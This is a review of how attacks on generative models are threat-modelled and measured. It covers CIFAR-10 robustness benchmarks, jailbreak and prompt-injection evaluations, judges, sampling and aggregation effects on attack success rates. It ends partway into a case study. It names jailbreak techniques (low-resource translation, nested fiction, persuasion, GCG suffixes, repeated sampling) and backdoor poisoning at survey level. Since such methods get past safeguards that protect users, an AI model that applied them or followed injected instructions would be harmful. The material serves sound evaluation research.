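# Threat models and evaluation standards for attacks and defences on generative models

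## Attacks, defences and threat models: the background

A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces new content, such as text, images, audio or code, in response to an input. The best-known kind is the large language model, the technology behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet, and then on smaller, curated sets of examples so that it answers helpfully and declines certain requests. Many products also let the model read documents, browse the web or operate other software.

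A large research literature describes attacks on generative models and defences against them. The main result is usually the percentage of test cases in which an attack succeeded, or how far a defence reduced that percentage. What the percentage means depends on who the attacker is assumed to be, what they may do, and what counts as success. A threat model states these assumptions.

### The main attacks

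A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should prevent, such as instructions for building a weapon. The attacker is the user. Some jailbreaks are role-play or persuasion that people write by hand, and others are strings of characters that a search program finds.

In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. A third party hides instructions in content the model processes, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against the user's intent. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) names unauthorised actions and the disclosure of sensitive information as the attacker's aims. Common targets are assistants that can act through other software.

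Membership inference and training-data extraction both aim to reveal information about a model's training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular item, such as a patient's record, was in that data. An attacker who is right more often than chance has already learned something. In extraction, the attacker gets the model to reproduce part of the data, such as a passage, an image or a private detail.

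In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker continues training the model on examples they choose until its safeguards weaken or disappear. They need either a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves) or access to a commercial service that lets customers fine-tune a model without having its weights.

Watermark removal instead targets a statistical signal that some developers build into a model's output so that a detector can later recognise the text or picture as machine-made. The attacker alters the output until the detector misses the signal, while trying to preserve the content's quality.

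### Where defences sit

Developers build model-level defences by training the model on known attacks paired with the desired responses, or by disturbing its internal representations during training so that it learns to behave well regardless. System-level defences leave the model unchanged and add safeguards around it, such as a filter on prompts, a filter on answers, or a step that randomly alters the prompt before the model receives it. Rando and colleagues list these approaches and judge that none yields a system whose security anyone can formally analyse or quantify.

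Filters were an early defence. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) describes one proposal from that year in which a second model checked every substring of a prompt for harmful content, and others in which the language model assessed its own answer. A filter can block an answer that the model alone would have given, so testing the model alone can give very different results from testing the product. The term "target system" therefore covers the model under attack together with its filters, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and generation settings.

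### What a threat model has to state

The standard account of threat models comes from research on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define a threat model as the conditions under which a defence is meant to be secure and the precise guarantee it offers. A threat model typically consists of assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

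An attacker's goal may be to cause any wrong answer or a particular one. The maker of a malware detector cares about malicious programs that pass as harmless, but may not care at all about harmless programs flagged as malicious. The attacker's knowledge can range from full access to the model's internals (white-box) to only the ability to query it (black-box). The attacker's capabilities are what they may change, and by how much.

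Carlini and colleagues insist that even research with no security purpose needs a threat model, because a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it. Without a threat model, they write, proposals for defences are often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". A laboratory might claim, for example, only that its classifier is robust. If it means robust against every attack, the claim is easily refuted, because an attacker could corrupt the weights or replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. If it means robust against an unspecified set of attacks, no experiment can refute the claim, because the laboratory can always say that a successful attack was not in the set.

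The same reasoning applies to attackers. If a defence is claimed to be safe only against changes up to a stated size on a stated measure, an attack that uses another measure may be valuable research, but under Carlini and colleagues' rule it does not break the defence. For example, the substring filter of 2023 came with a certified guarantee. Schwinn and colleagues got round it by letting the attacker change the harmful request, which the original threat model had held fixed. The guarantee still held under that threat model, but it lost its practical value because real users can word their requests however they like.

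A threat model can be precise and still be inadequate. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call for threat models with attacker goals inspired by real systems. They also want the contest to be non-trivial, meaning that no practical attack or defence should always succeed.

### The classical case: 8/255

The most clearly specified threat model in the field is for a small problem, sorting the tiny colour photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten categories, such as airplanes, cats, frogs and trucks. Each colour value of each pixel is a number from 0 to 255. The attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8, about 3 per cent of the range, a change people mostly don't notice. The attack succeeds if the classifier then picks a wrong category. In the usual version, the attacker knows everything about the classifier.

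Write *x* for the image, *y* for its correct label, *f* for the classifier and δ for the change to the image. With colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the set of allowed changes is

$$S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255\},$$

where the double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single value. Let *L* be a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Carlini and colleagues give the worst-case loss as one common definition of robustness, and for this problem it is

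$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right].$$

The maximum inside the brackets represents the attacker, who looks for the most damaging allowed change to one image. The expectation outside averages the result over images. If *L* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the whole expression is the share of images on which some allowed change causes an error. One minus that share is the robust accuracy, or accuracy under attack, which is the score researchers report.

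The maximum matters because rare failures barely affect an average. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A test with a million trials has just under a 0.1 per cent chance of catching a failure, but an adversary searches for one deliberately instead of sampling at random.

The same formula also gives developers a training objective. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) frames training as a problem in two layers. The inner layer finds the worst change to each image, and the outer layer adjusts the model to minimise the resulting loss. This approach is called adversarial training, and it remains the most widely studied family of defences for image classifiers.

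### One number on one scale

With goal, knowledge, capability and success all fixed, researchers could put defences side by side. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard on this footing. They test each classifier with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that run in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to turn. A classifier gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four. Some entries from the CIFAR-10 table of RobustBench, whose dated entries run to 2024, show the range:

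| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest accuracy under any known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, from the 2017 paper | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Top entry (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |

An undefended classifier labels nearly 95 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly, but none once an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 255. Under the same limit, the best defence on the leaderboard labels almost three quarters correctly. Small differences in the limit matter enough that the leaderboard includes a note on entries whose developers used 7.9/255 instead of 8/255.

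A fixed threat model also made it possible to refute a defence's claims. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Its attacks broke six completely and one partly. Each attack stayed within the threat model that the defence's own paper had stated, so nobody could dismiss the results as falling outside it.

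The scale also provides two checks on the attack. A larger allowance should never make an attacker less successful, and an attacker with no limit should always succeed, since they can replace the picture. Athalye and colleagues advise treating a failure of either check as a flaw in the attack, not as evidence that the defence works.

Even here, the reported score is only an estimate of the quantity in the formula, because computing the exact maximum over all allowed changes to an image is generally intractable. Attacks find only some of the damaging changes, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. MeanSparse scored 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, the highest in the table, but a further attack lowered its score to 73.10 per cent and moved it to second place. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, still presents it as the most robust model at 75.28 per cent, which is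 true only if models are ranked by AutoAttack alone. A further attack also lowered another entry's score from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent.

Croce and colleagues made comparison reliable by limiting which classifiers could enter. For instance, they excluded classifiers with random components, because standard attacks often fail against these even when they are no more robust. Robust accuracy also does not measure how much a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. Bunzel compared the leaderboard's 98 defended CIFAR-10 models with undefended ones and found that, on ordinary photographs, the defended models scored on average 12 percentage points below the best undefended model. The gap was 7.6 points against undefended models of the same or a similar design. This is a fairer estimate of the accuracy lost to the defence itself, although many of those matches are approximate.

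### What the bound leaves out

Few real attackers have any reason to limit their changes to 8/255 per pixel. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and must evade an automated copyright detector. The viewers want the attacker to succeed, so they will tolerate cropping, a thick border or a recording of a television screen as long as they can follow the fight. These changes all far exceed the 8/255 limit, so a detector with perfect robust accuracy within that limit might miss them all.

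Researchers therefore call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient for security. Carlini and colleagues argue that a system that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too. Such a system might still hold up if a real attacker is weaker in other respects, with no access to the model's internals or no control over individual pixels. Carlini and colleagues conclude that the bounded problem is highly limited but still worth solving. Gilmer and colleagues are more critical of papers that cite security to justify work on this problem, because they think it corresponds to no specific security concern. Both groups accept that the bound describes real attackers poorly, but they disagree about how much one learns from a well-defined exercise.

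The bound is also flawed on its own terms, because it assumes that a change of 8/255 never alters what the picture shows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, with a small human study of images that had fooled their best classifier. They estimate that about one attacked image in ten no longer fits its original label, which would put human accuracy under attack at about 90 per cent. A classifier that saw exactly as people do would lose those ten points for giving reasonable answers. The top score of 73.71 per cent is about 26 points below a perfect score but only about 16 below this human ceiling.

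### Attack success rate

Papers on generative models mostly report the attack success rate (ASR), the observed fraction of attack goals judged to have been achieved. Suppose a tester tries a jailbreak on each of 50 requests that a chatbot should refuse, and judges that 20 of the answers give the attacker what they wanted. The ASR is 20 out of 50, or 40 per cent. Researchers almost always let the attacker write any prompt, so there is usually no limit on the attack comparable to the 8/255 bound on pixel changes in images.

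Even for image classifiers, ASR can be calculated in more than one way. The 2017 classifier in the table classifies 87.14 per cent of images correctly without an attack and 44.04 per cent with one. An evaluator who counts every wrong answer under attack as a success gets an ASR of 56 per cent. One who counts only images that the classifier got right before the attack gets 43.10 out of 87.14, or 49 per cent. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ in which images they count.

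An evaluation that uses several attacks also needs a way to combine their results. Suppose one jailbreak method achieves 12 of 50 goals and another achieves 14, with 6 in common. The average success rate is 26 per cent and the better method's is 28 per cent, but an attacker who can use both achieves 20 goals, or 40 per cent. Carlini and colleagues recommend the last measure, which takes the most successful attack on each example before averaging, because a real adversary has no reason to use only one method.

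## Why published results cannot be lined up

Published attack success rates for language models cannot be ranked the way the CIFAR-10 leaderboard ranks image classifiers. Schwinn and colleagues noted in October 2023 that the field had no established benchmark and no agreed threat model for adversarial prompts, and they feared it would repeat the faulty defence evaluations of computer vision. Researchers have since built many benchmarks, but they still disagree about what to measure and how.

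Rando and colleagues attribute the trouble to the problems themselves, which they consider harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older ones about images. Their position paper was titled *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* at a 2025 workshop. The version that appeared at the ICML conference in 2026 has a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

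### Harm without a definition, attacks without a limit

An image classifier is wrong when its label differs from the correct one. A chatbot produces free text, so somebody has to decide whether that text is harmful. Developers' rules on this are broad, and reasonable people apply them differently. The decision can also require expertise, since a layperson cannot tell whether a bomb built from supposed instructions would work.

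Early papers counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals. Most researchers now have another language model, the judge, decide. Rando and colleagues call this circular, because it replaces one fuzzy notion of harm with another model's. Using a judge also lets a defence score well without being safe. In the extreme case, a developer could build the judge into the product as a filter and block every answer it flags. The defence would then get a perfect score even if the judge misses many harmful answers.

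The lack of a limit on inputs has a different cause. The 8/255 rule exists because the right label depends on the picture, so the attacker has to leave the picture recognisable. A model should never produce bomb instructions, whatever the prompt, so any prompt is a fair attack and there is no obvious limit to set.

Attackers may even change the model. Someone who could fine-tune an image classifier would trivially defeat it by making it inaccurate. But a person who wants dangerous information from a chatbot does not mind if the model gets worse at everything else, so researchers treat fine-tuning and pruning (removing some of the weights) as serious attacks. A user can also get harmful output by pasting in a harmful text and asking the model to repeat it, but this teaches the user nothing and exposes no real weakness. Rando and colleagues find no agreed standard for ruling out such cases.

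### Training data without edges

Attacks on training data require a clear distinction between what was in the data and what was not. For a small image classifier, the researcher has the full list of training images. Developers train language models on much of the internet, where the same content appears in many places, and they rarely publish the exact training data. A model might be able to summarise much of the plot of Harry Potter from encyclopedia pages and reviews without having been trained on the book.

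The usual test of membership inference compares training items with other items drawn from the same source. When researchers outside the company that trained the model have no such set, they collect "non-members" afterwards. These often differ from the training data in other ways, so an attack can look successful by detecting those differences. A cleaner check is to retrain the model without the item and compare the two versions. Researchers do this with CIFAR-10 classifiers but cannot afford to do it with a large language model.

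### Weak searches and moving targets

A measured attack success rate also depends on how well the attacker searched, so a low rate may reflect a strong defence or just a poor search. With images, a program can calculate which small change to each pixel increases the classifier's error most, and such programs found worse failures than people did. Text is made of separate units called tokens, which cannot be changed by small amounts, and harm has no loss function to maximise. Search programs therefore maximise a substitute, usually the probability that the model opens its answer with a phrase of agreement. Rando and colleagues describe the result as close to random search, and they cite a 2024 paper by Li and colleagues in which human attackers beat automated ones.

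Results on commercial systems are also hard to compare because companies update the systems without notice, sometimes to block newly published attacks. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which had three dated versions and a default that could move from one to the next. Two papers that both name GPT-4o may report attacks on different models. Companies can also change the filters around the model. Anyone with a copy of an open model's weights can rerun a known version, although numerical precision, hardware and software can still affect its behaviour.

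Rando and colleagues mark which difficulties affect each of six research areas. In poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training data, sometimes to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a specific trigger activates. In unlearning, developers try to remove knowledge from a trained model. Developers of "un-finetunable" models want safeguards that survive further training by an attacker.

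| Research area | Defining success | Bounding attacks | Delimiting data | Searching for attacks | Principled defences | Measuring harm and usefulness | Reproducing results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Un-finetunable models | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Poisoning and backdoors | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Prompt injection | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | yes |
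| Membership inference | yes | – | yes | – | – | – | yes |
| Unlearning | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |

The marks are coarse. Prompt injection has one under "defining success", although Rando and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that its goal is often clear. If the attacker wants an assistant to send an unauthorised email, a tester can check whether the email was sent. It is harder to build a realistic test environment with mail, files and other tools.

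### The case against the pessimists

Rando and colleagues raise several objections to their own position, including that the work may have become harder only because researchers have finally taken on the real problem. Researchers could define a bounded exercise for language models too, for instance by letting the attacker add only a prefix of fixed length, but they have mostly chosen not to because real attackers face no such limit. This is a good defence of the field's priorities, and Gilmer and colleagues asked for this kind of realism in 2018, but it does not make the resulting numbers easier to compare.

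Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than errors in image classification. They argue that a classifier must label guacamole "guacamole" and never give a cat that label, whereas a chatbot only has to refuse to explain explosives, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that look innocent.

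Others argue that layers of safeguards may reduce the chance of failure enough, even without a guarantee. Rando and colleagues accept that such layers have clearly protected users. They worry that outsiders cannot rigorously test a complex, secret system, so its weaknesses may stay hidden until someone exploits them.

The most direct objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues grant that this may be generally true in the average case, but they see barely any improvement in the worst case, since most models still produce harmful output under attack. The paper is therefore milder than its title. Better average behaviour is real progress for a company that worries about casual misuse, but it is much less reassuring where a single successful attack could do great damage.

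They recommend that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding. Showing that a product can produce dangerous material is useful even without a precise success rate. For scientific work, they prefer narrow, formal problems that allow proper comparison.

### Noise at every stage

Even if researchers agreed on definitions, their results would still contain a good deal of measurement error. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) examines the evaluation process from the choice of requests to the final verdict.

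Common test sets contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and many papers use a subset of 40, 50 or 100, often with no explanation of how it was chosen. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 42 to 58 per cent, so two attacks whose measured rates differ by several points may be equally effective.

Beyer and colleagues show the consequences with a claim from 2024. Guan and colleagues had reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 improved on existing models in two ways at once, by resisting more harmful requests and refusing fewer harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the public test sets, estimating the counts from a published chart:

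- On 313 harmful requests, o1 behaved correctly 274 times and Claude 247 times. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about four times in a thousand.
- On 250 harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, o1 did well 232 times and Claude 222 times. Chance would produce that gap about 12 times in a hundred, too often to support a firm conclusion.
- When people checked the answers to the harmful requests, the scores were 92 and 90 per cent. The clear lead on harmful requests had come from an automated judge that underrated Claude more than o1.

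Beyer and colleagues still consider the original finding sound, but only because Guan and colleagues also used larger private test sets, which outsiders cannot check.

Small software details also affect the attack success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, a 2023 program that searches for a string of characters to add to a request, against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. They varied the template around the user's message, the filter for unusable tokens and the numerical precision of the weights. The success rate ranged from 71 to 85 per cent with a system prompt and was 47 per cent without one. On the older Llama 2, failing to account for a single whitespace token cut the rate from 91 to 63 per cent. Each test used 100 requests, so by the group's own statistical standard a gap of six or eight points could be chance, but the 28-point drop is too large to be.

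The substitute goal in automated searches introduces its own bias. Nearly all the target phrases supplied with the test sets have the same wording. A model that would naturally agree in different words is harder to steer towards that phrase, so it looks more robust than it is. A defence trained on those phrases benefits even more. R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, was relatively robust to other attacks that aimed for the standard phrase, but it remained vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt.

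Most papers also report each attack at one setting, typically the one with the highest ASR, and do not show how well it works on a smaller budget. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) reports that, in the two attack families it discusses, other variants succeeded on requests that the best single configuration had missed. A developer who patches only against the reported configuration may leave the model vulnerable to those variants.

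The next source of error is how the model generates its answers. Evaluators usually have it choose the most probable token at every step, which in principle gives the same answer each time. Real chatbots choose tokens with some randomness, so a model can pass the test and still produce harmful text in a fraction of ordinary conversations.

Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on 5.27 million responses from ten attacks and 25 models. One judge applied a stricter success criterion and consistently gave lower success rates. Because the gap between the judges varied widely, reaching 25 points for some attacks and 24 for some models, the choice of judge can change which attack or model ranks higher.

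### Why researchers work this way

Limited compute and money explain much of this practice. With its default settings, GCG runs the model about 256,000 times for each request, and few university groups have the resources to repeat that over thousands of requests. Small test sets let them try ideas quickly and are enough when an effect is large. Beyer and colleagues cite work that used only 50 requests to show convincingly that attacks adapted to a particular model reach very high success rates. Automated judges are popular because paying people to read every answer would be far too expensive.

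Shared software would remove some of the inconsistency, but in the group's experience researchers find the existing toolboxes inflexible, unreliable and hard to learn. Universities and journals give little credit for maintaining them. Each team therefore writes its own code and picks its own subset of requests. This can save money on one paper but cost the field more overall, because the next team has to rerun every earlier method to make a fair comparison.

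Beyer and colleagues also argue, more optimistically, that image generation advanced rapidly even though its standard metrics often did not match human perception. The analogy is only partly convincing, because people can judge which of two images is better by looking at them, but cannot tell by inspection whether a defence will withstand the next attack.

### How far the numbers can move

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much these choices can change a result. They ran eight jailbreak methods on the same 50 requests against three small open models: Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, both from 2023, and Qwen3 8B from 2025. They then applied three judges. A keyword rule counted every answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second judge was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third was a larger Qwen3 model following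 the written criteria of StrongREJECT, a benchmark that also asks how specific and convincing an answer is. Averaged over the three models, the success rates for four of the attacks were:

| Attack | Keyword rule | Classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
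| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Mean of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Low-resource languages are those with little text available for training, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Translating requests into them ranked first of the eight attacks under the keyword rule and last under Qwen3. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's final answers, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such an answer contains no refusal, but it doesn't help the attacker. Readers cannot apply a fixed correction for the choice of judge, because the classifier gave translation a far higher score than Qwen3 did and DeepInception a far lower one.

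Results changed by a similarly large amount when the budget changed. On Vicuna, with Qwen3 as the judge, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64 per cent of goals and DeepInception on 32 per cent, but rewriting could use up to 25 responses from the model and DeepInception only one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five responses, DeepInception rose to 66 per cent and rewriting fell to 16 per cent. The new rules also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, which gave it fewer starting points. The experiment therefore shows that the ranking depends on the set-up, but it cannot isolate the effect of the number of responses.

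In another test, Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the original requests without any attack. With one answer per request, none of the 50 succeeded under any judge. They then collected 100 answers to each request at the software's default level of randomness. At least one answer counted as a success for 100 per cent of requests under the keyword rule, 80 per cent under the classifier and 50 per cent under Qwen3. Some of these answers were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. One of the researchers read the answers informally and put the figure at about 42 per cent. A jailbreak that gets 100 attempts should therefore be compared with 100 attempts at the plain request.

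These percentages cannot be used to judge current commercial systems, since the models are small and two of the three are old. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment, test for statistical significance, or check the Qwen3 judge against independent human labels. The same Qwen3 model also helped to run the persuasion and PAIR attacks, which may have favoured those attacks. Even so, chance cannot plausibly explain why one judge counted 144 successes in 150 cases and another counted 4. The translated requests show how this difference arose.

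Results that cannot be compared with one another may still be accurate under their own settings. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published jailbreaks and tested each under settings as close as possible to those of its original paper. The new success rates were on average only 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Individual results differed by an average of 5.7 points in either direction, with extremes of 16 points below and 20 above. This suggests that differences in settings are a bigger obstacle to comparison than failed replication. Similarly, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that choices outside the attacks could influence earlier benchmark results. The close agreement in *Jailbreak Foundry* is a little overstated, though, because the agents got another chance to improve a rebuilt attack that fell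 more than ten points short but made no matching correction when one scored too high.

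## What an attack success rate estimates

Researchers use attack success rates to support claims that go well beyond the tests they ran. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, illustrate the gap between tests and claims with a clinical trial. Doctors assign patients at random to a standard treatment or a new one. Three years later, 40 per cent of patients on the standard treatment are alive, compared with 65 per cent of those on the new one.

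In the trial, 65% of patients survived with the new treatment, compared with 40% with the other. A doctor who prescribes the new treatment because of this result is making an inference about patients who were not in the trial. The two percentages estimate the survival rates that the treatments would produce in the whole patient population. Statisticians call an unknown quantity of this kind an estimand. Calling the new treatment superior requires a further judgement, because side effects, cost and access may matter as well as survival.

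A paper that reports a success rate of 65 per cent for its own jailbreak and 40 per cent for a rival usually generalises from the test requests to other harmful requests and treats the higher rate as proof of a better attack, without stating either step.

### Three parts of a threat model

To define the estimand, Chouldechova and colleagues write the threat model as three parts,

$$\mathcal{M} = (s, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{C}).$$

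The success criterion *s* takes a request and the system's response and returns 1 if the response truly counts as a success and 0 otherwise. The goal distribution 𝒟 is the population of harmful requests the tester wants to draw a conclusion about. The conditions 𝒞 specify what the attacker knows, what they may do and what resources they may use, including whether they can develop the attack on the target system or only on another model.

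Testers never work with *s* or 𝒟 directly. Where a company's policy defines the harm, *s* is the ruling an expert would give on each response, and few projects can afford one for every answer. They use substitutes:

| What the claim is about | What the tester has |
|---|---|
| Success criterion *s* | Judge *J*, a person, keyword rule or model |
| Goal distribution 𝒟 | Test requests *D*, a finite list |
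| Estimand α, the true probability of success | Observed attack success rate |

The tester also needs an aggregation rule, which turns the results of several attempts at one goal into a single verdict. The rate counts goals, not attempts, so 500 prompts aimed at 50 goals normally give a rate out of 50. A more generous aggregation rule raises that rate even if the attack is no better.

Stating all three parts makes a claim precise, but doesn't ensure that it measures the right thing. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who defines harmful output as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could measure the rate of such responses almost perfectly, but it would have nothing to do with safety.

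### Coherence and validity

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together suffice for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the estimands make sense to compare. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition however many patients it enrolled. The second, measurement validity, requires that each observed rate be a sound measurement of its own estimand.

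Comparisons between kinds of harm are often incoherent. A paper may report that a chatbot is more vulnerable to requests for adult content than to requests about crime, but nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the two sets of requests, so one set may be much easier than the other. The comparison would be coherent if each set represented what people ask a deployed system, because the two rates would then describe how often each kind of harm occurs in use.

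A validity problem arises when the test requests do not represent the goals in the claim. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 jailbreak methods on models from before 2025, using 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories of forbidden use. Without any jailbreak, Llama 2 7B answered 31 per cent of the requests and Vicuna 7B answered 52 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps.

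They also checked the ten requests on political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, arguably in seven and clearly not in two. Several requests only asked whether the model could do something forbidden. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80 per cent in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented them as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban. Others might classify some borderline requests differently, but a test with one clear violation in ten cannot support that conclusion.

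The judge can also make a measurement invalid, for instance by misclassifying one system's answers more often than another's. Using the same judge and requests for every system does not guarantee a fair comparison, because if a developer trains a new model on a public test set, the test no longer measures the same thing for that model. Tests with different material can still give comparable results. A test of toxic speech in Canada needs different material in English and French, but the results can be comparable if both versions apply the same definition. Standard benchmarks therefore help only to the extent that they keep the estimand the same.

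### One attempt or many

The aggregation rule has the largest effect on the estimand. Let *P* be a goal from 𝒟, and let *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on be the responses to successive attempts at it. The one-shot rate is

$$\alpha_1 = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[s(R_1; P) = 1\big],$$

and the best-of-*K* rate is

$$\alpha_K = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{k \le K} s(R_k; P) = 1\Big].$$

The maximum equals 1 if at least one of the *K* responses succeeds.

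Suppose each attempt at a particular goal succeeds with probability *p*. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *K* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, so the attacker achieves the goal at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Averaging over goals gives

$$\alpha_K = \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[1 - (1 - p(P))^K\big].$$

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) use this formula for jailbreaks as well as for mathematics and programming problems in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They point out that it assumes fresh attempts with a fixed chance of success, which excludes attackers who read each refusal and adjust the next prompt. The formula therefore doesn't apply to such attackers, although the definition of α_K still does.

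The average one-shot rate does not determine the best-of-*K* rate. Each population of goals below has a one-shot rate of 10 per cent:

| Population of goals | *K* = 1 | *K* = 10 | *K* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal has *p* = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.995 |
| Half have *p* = 0.2, the rest 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| A tenth have *p* = 1, the rest 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A test that makes one attempt per goal cannot distinguish a system where every attempt has a 10% chance of success, whatever the goal, from one where attacks always succeed on a tenth of the goals and never on the rest. An attacker who keeps retrying will eventually achieve nearly every goal on the first system but gains nothing from retrying on the second. A developer would also repair the two systems differently.

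For the same reason, the ranking of two attacks can reverse as the number of attempts grows. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model from 2025, using 159 requests. One attack randomly changed letters and capitals in the request. The other, ADV-LLM, used a model trained to write adversarial endings. ADV-LLM succeeded more often on the first attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. By 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93 per cent of requests and ADV-LLM on 75 per cent.

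An "attempt" is ambiguous when an attacker can both alter a request and collect several responses to each version. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) counts alterations and responses separately, because responses to the same altered request share its chance of success. Suppose half of all alterations always work and half never do, so that a single attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success. An attacker who collects ten responses to one alteration still has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, while an attacker who collects one response to each of ten alterations has a 99.9 per cent chance.

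### Several things called "Top-1"

The estimand also depends on whether a paper credits a goal to any attack in a set or reports only the single best attack's rate. With τ for one attack in a set *T*, and *L* for the target system, the two versions are

$$\Pr_{P}\Big[\max_{\tau \in T} s\big(L(\tau(P)); P\big) = 1\Big] \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{\tau \in T}\, \Pr_{P}\big[s\big(L(\tau(P)); P\big) = 1\big].$$

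Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" is used for two different measures. Chu and colleagues use it for the rate at which at least one of several attacks on a goal succeeds, while the paper that introduced the GPTFuzzer jailbreak uses it for the success rate of the best single template.

An attack success rate can depend heavily on the choice of what to measure. *Do Anything Now* (2023) reports an average success rate of 68.5 per cent over all the jailbreak prompts it tested and 99.8 per cent for the most effective one. With no jailbreak, the rates for individual models ran from 41 to 86 per cent. The models are now obsolete, but an abstract could have quoted any of these figures as the attack success rate.

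Choosing the best attack on the same requests used to score it also inflates the result. If 20 templates each have a true success rate of 40 per cent and are tested on 50 requests, the highest score will be about 53 per cent on average, assuming their results vary independently. Choosing the template on one set of requests and scoring it on another removes this bias. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first procedure in-sample and the second transfer. Here, "transfer" means applying a template to new requests, whereas a transfer attack moves from one model to another.

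### A comparison of 392 attempts with one

Chouldechova and colleagues' main case study concerns Generation Exploitation, an attack that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023. The attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the decoding settings, which control how randomly the model picks each token. On Llama 2 13B, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89 per cent, against 31 per cent for GCG, the search program that adds a string of characters to the request. They concluded that their attack was more effective.

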